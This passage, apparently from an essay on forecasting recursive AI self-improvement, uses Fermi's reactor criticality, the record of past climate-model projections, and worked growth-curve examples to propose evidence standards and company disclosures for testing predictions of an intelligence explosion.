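The research gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research. The share passed on is the part of this gain that survives testing and training and reaches the next system. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and dies away if R is below 1. The speed of progress does not show whether R is above 1, because a company can also speed up by buying chips, and a loop with R only just above 1 looks like ordinary progress at first.

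Physicists use a similar number for nuclear reactors, and they have predicted when it would pass 1. In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. The reproduction factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A small pile of uranium loses too many neutrons through its surface to keep a reaction going, but k rises as the pile grows.

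In late 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how they tracked the pile's approach to the critical point. Uranium releases a few neutrons on its own, so the team could measure activity at the centre of the pile long before k reached 1.

The neutron count was hard to extrapolate because it would rise towards infinity as k approached 1, so the team divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count. This ratio would have stayed constant as the pile grew if the materials had been only just good enough to sustain a reaction in an infinitely large pile. With better materials, it would fall and reach zero at the critical size. The last column of the table comes from extending a straight line through the ratios in that row and the row above.

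| Layers built | Neutron count per minute | Ratio | Critical layer by straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 41 | 850 | 98 | 50 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

With just over half the layers in place, even this crude method came within seven layers of the right answer, about 56. The team stopped at layer 57, where k was about 1.0006.

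During the test on 2 December, they pulled out a neutron-absorbing control rod in stages. According to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*, Fermi pointed to where the rising line on the chart would level off, and it leveled off there. With the absorbers fully out, the intensity doubled about once a minute.

Earlier experiments on the separate materials had been less accurate. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, reports that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height required by the most cautious estimates. Fermi concluded that those experiments had probably underestimated k by only 0.003 or 0.004. Studies of how much AI helps with single research tasks are useful in the same way as the experiments on separate materials, but small errors matter near the threshold, so researchers also need to measure the whole feedback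 loop.

The reactor also shows why a forecast needs the generation time as well as the feedback strength. At a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons takes nearly 1,200 generations to double, which took about a minute in the reactor. A feedback loop with the same k and a generation time of six months would take almost 600 years to double its output.

Fermi's team had several advantages that AI forecasters lack. They knew from theory that the ratio would reach zero at the critical size. They could add one layer at a time and repeat a measurement by moving the rods. Uranium behaved the same way in layer 56 as in layer 15, while each generation of AI brings new methods and harder problems.

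Burtsev had no direct measurements of the quantities that make up R and used illustrative values in simulations. In one simulation, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches human-level general ability, so even a well-measured R above 1 would not guarantee runaway growth.

### Climate projections and the temperatures that followed

Climate scientists cannot build a climate in stages to test their projections, so they have to wait and compare the projections with later temperatures. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison for models published between 1970 and 2007.

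A climate projection can be wrong because the model misrepresents how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or because the assumed future emissions were wrong. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. For example, if a model projects 1.0°C of warming from two units of forcing, but only 1.6 units occur and the world warms by 0.8°C, the temperature forecast is 25% too high. The model's response to forcing is still correct, because the projected and observed warming are both 0.5°C per unit.

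By this second test, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations, two were too high and one was too low, according to the summary in the blog post *Simply put* (2023). The climate scientists' website RealClimate (2019) links to the study's data and code, which anyone can check.

In 1988 James Hansen and colleagues also published projections for three scenarios, which RealClimate still compares with new measurements. In its January 2026 update, observed temperatures were slightly below the projection for the middle scenario.

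Accurate predictions from older models do not guarantee that newer ones will be accurate. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that the latest generation of climate models shows, on average, about 25% more warming over the past 55 years than thermometers do, because some of the models are too sensitive to carbon dioxide.

AI forecasters could separate feedback from investment in the same way. They could predict, for example, that if computing power triples and the number of researchers doubles, software efficiency will rise fourfold. If investors then withdrew their money, others could still test the predicted effect of computing power and researchers on efficiency. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 combines assumptions about spending and technology, so if it turns out wrong, that alone would not show which assumptions failed.

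The success of past climate models shows how to test a long-range forecast. But those models projected fairly steady warming, so their success doesn't show that anyone can forecast a runaway process. Fermi's reactor is better evidence that this is possible, because his team predicted when its chain reaction would start to sustain itself.

### A standard for singularity forecasts

Together with the features of a well-supported theory, such as risky predictions that come true, these examples suggest what a compelling forecast of runaway acceleration should contain:

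- A defined quantity. One candidate is the amount of useful AI research that a fixed amount of computing power produces, with judges who do not know whether a person or an AI system did the work. "Recursive self-improvement" is too vague. METR notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for super-exponential or fully autonomous growth.
- A measured feedback strength and generation time. Researchers should estimate both for the whole loop and over several generations of AI, to see whether the feedback is getting stronger and the generations shorter.
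- Rival models with different predictions. Supporters of an explosion, a one-off speed-up, steady exponential growth and an S-curve should all publish figures, dates and margins of error before the results are in.
- Tests on new data. The results should come from later AI systems and include work that computers cannot check automatically.
- Independent access and replication. Outsiders should be able to examine the important data and publish what they find, and a second team should repeat the work elsewhere. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic met only part of this standard.
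- Conditions of failure. Forecasters should say which result, by which date, would make them abandon the forecast.

Replication at several companies would also test whether the companies accelerate one another. Burtsev shows that an industry can be above the threshold even if every company in it is below it. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own research, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published ideas and tools. Their combined R is 1.1. Someone who measured only the feedback inside one company would wrongly conclude that improvements were dying away.

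The number of successful predictions needed depends on the starting probability and on how risky the predictions are. Suppose the hypothesis starts at 10%, and its supporters register a prediction that has a 60% chance of coming true if they are right and 5% if they are wrong. Success would raise the probability to 57%. A second success of the same kind, from another company and by a different method, would raise it to 94%. If the first prediction failed, the probability would fall to about 4%.

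### When an exponential and a hyperbola part

Suppose researchers measure how much useful AI research a fixed amount of computing power produces, and each measurement may be wrong by up to 20% in either direction. For three years, the figures fit an exponential that doubles every year. They also fit a hyperbola with a growth exponent of 1.2, which becomes infinite after about 8.8 years:

exponential = 2^t

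hyperbola = (1 − t/8.82)^(−5)

A third forecaster expects growth to speed up once, after year 3, and then stay at 2.6-fold a year.

| Year (t) | Exponential | One-off speed-up | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 32 | 54 | 66 |
| 6 | 64 | 141 | 300 |

During the first three years, the curves are never more than 10% apart, so the measurements cannot distinguish them. The hyperbola rises more than 20% above the exponential between nine and ten months after the year-3 measurement, but a single result could still fit both curves, because it could be 20% above the exponential and 20% below the hyperbola. One result can no longer fit both once the hyperbola is 1.5 times as high as the exponential, almost 17 months after year 3.

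The hyperbola and the one-off speed-up take longer to tell apart. They differ by only about 1% in year 4, and it takes about two and a half years for them to separate clearly. This comparison matters most for interpreting the recent doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic.

Less accurate measurements would delay the answer further. If they could be wrong by up to 50%, it would take about two and a half years to tell the hyperbola apart from even the original exponential.

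Forecasters should also register their curves in advance. Suppose growth follows the hyperbola, but supporters of the exponential are allowed to adjust their curve after seeing the year-4 result. They could then choose growth of 2.08-fold a year, which fits all five measurements to within 20%. No exponential fits all the measurements up to year 5 that closely, so the adjustment would delay a clear answer by about a year.

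### The data companies could release

Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish about their use of AI in research. Toner and colleagues call these releases patchy. Collecting the data costs money, the results may help competitors, and companies may select figures that attract investors.

Of the useful indicators listed at the workshop, three stood out as especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of task that AI can complete, the pace of progress in AI research, and researchers' impressions. Other indicators would be very valuable but harder to collect, including how well AI handles messy tasks and learns new skills as it works.

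Cunningham and colleagues derive a more technical list from their model of the feedback loop. The table combines their main requests with others from CSET and Ord.

| Data | Who asks for it | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train each model since 2024 | Cunningham and colleagues | How fast algorithms are improving |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI systems, year by year | Cunningham and colleagues; CSET | How fast research effort is growing, and how much each input contributes |
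| Trials that compare researchers using more and less capable AI | Cunningham and colleagues | How much research a gain in AI ability adds |
| AI's results on real training problems, and its share of technical advances | Cunningham and colleagues | How much AI can contribute by itself |
| Efficiency of algorithms in small and large models | Cunningham and colleagues | Whether software can keep improving without more chips |
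| Size and difficulty of the tasks staff hand over to AI | CSET | How far automation has gone |
| Gap between the best internal model and the best public one | CSET | How much progress public tests miss |
| Generation times, especially for the main stages of training | Ord | How quickly the feedback loop can turn |

Some partial figures are almost impossible to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by its own AI systems had grown 100-fold in six months. A 100-fold rise could take the share from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect the strength of the feedback loop, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would change it greatly.

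Companies could test whether computing power is a bottleneck by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with double the researchers, double the computing power, or double both. If they expected little gain from extra researchers alone, that would be evidence of a computing bottleneck, but it would be only as reliable as the managers' judgement.

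Workshop participants disagreed about whether governments should require disclosure. Some with government experience said that companies already share information informally, and that strict rules could lead company lawyers to restrict what they share. One compromise is to give a government agency the sensitive details and the public a summary. That would protect trade secrets, but other scientists could replicate the findings only if the agency also gave them access to the details.

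### Results that would count for or against

The most useful data would distinguish between the four models from the workshop. The next table shows what each model implies if a company's staff and computing power stay fixed, or if researchers correct for growth in both.

| Model | Pace of progress | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Keeps rising from one generation to the next | Shrinks towards nothing |
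| Fizzle | Slows down, even with AI doing most of the research | Shrinks |
| Amdahl's law | May rise for a while, but not beyond a limit | The same hard tasks, year after year |
| Expanding pie | May be very fast, but depends on people | New kinds of task keep appearing |

The strongest evidence for an intelligence explosion would be a feedback loop that several teams measured as strong enough to sustain acceleration, and that kept strengthening over several generations of AI. Rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues put the loop below that strength so far. They consider tracking the loop's strength, and extrapolating when it might cross the threshold, arguably the most important measurement anyone could make. This measurement would resemble Fermi's ratio, which his team used to predict the critical point while the pile was still below it.

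A crossing would be more convincing if generation times were also falling, progress accelerated in line with the registered forecasts, and the gains extended to work that has no automatic checks. Showing a radical break would also require evidence from outside AI research. Nordhaus's economic tests could provide some of it, though probably late.

Several results would count against the hypothesis. The feedback loop could remain too weak to sustain acceleration even as AI took over more of the research. Generation times could stop falling because training runs and experiments cannot go any faster. Progress at Anthropic could settle at its new pace, as the one-off model predicts. Each would be weak evidence after six months and much stronger evidence after several generations of AI.

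The prediction would fail most clearly if AI did almost all the research at a leading company for two or three years and progress did not keep accelerating, after adjusting for changes in computing power. A software-driven explosion would then be very unlikely with the methods of that time. Slower feedback loops through better chips and a richer economy would remain possible, but their supporters would need to register separate forecasts.
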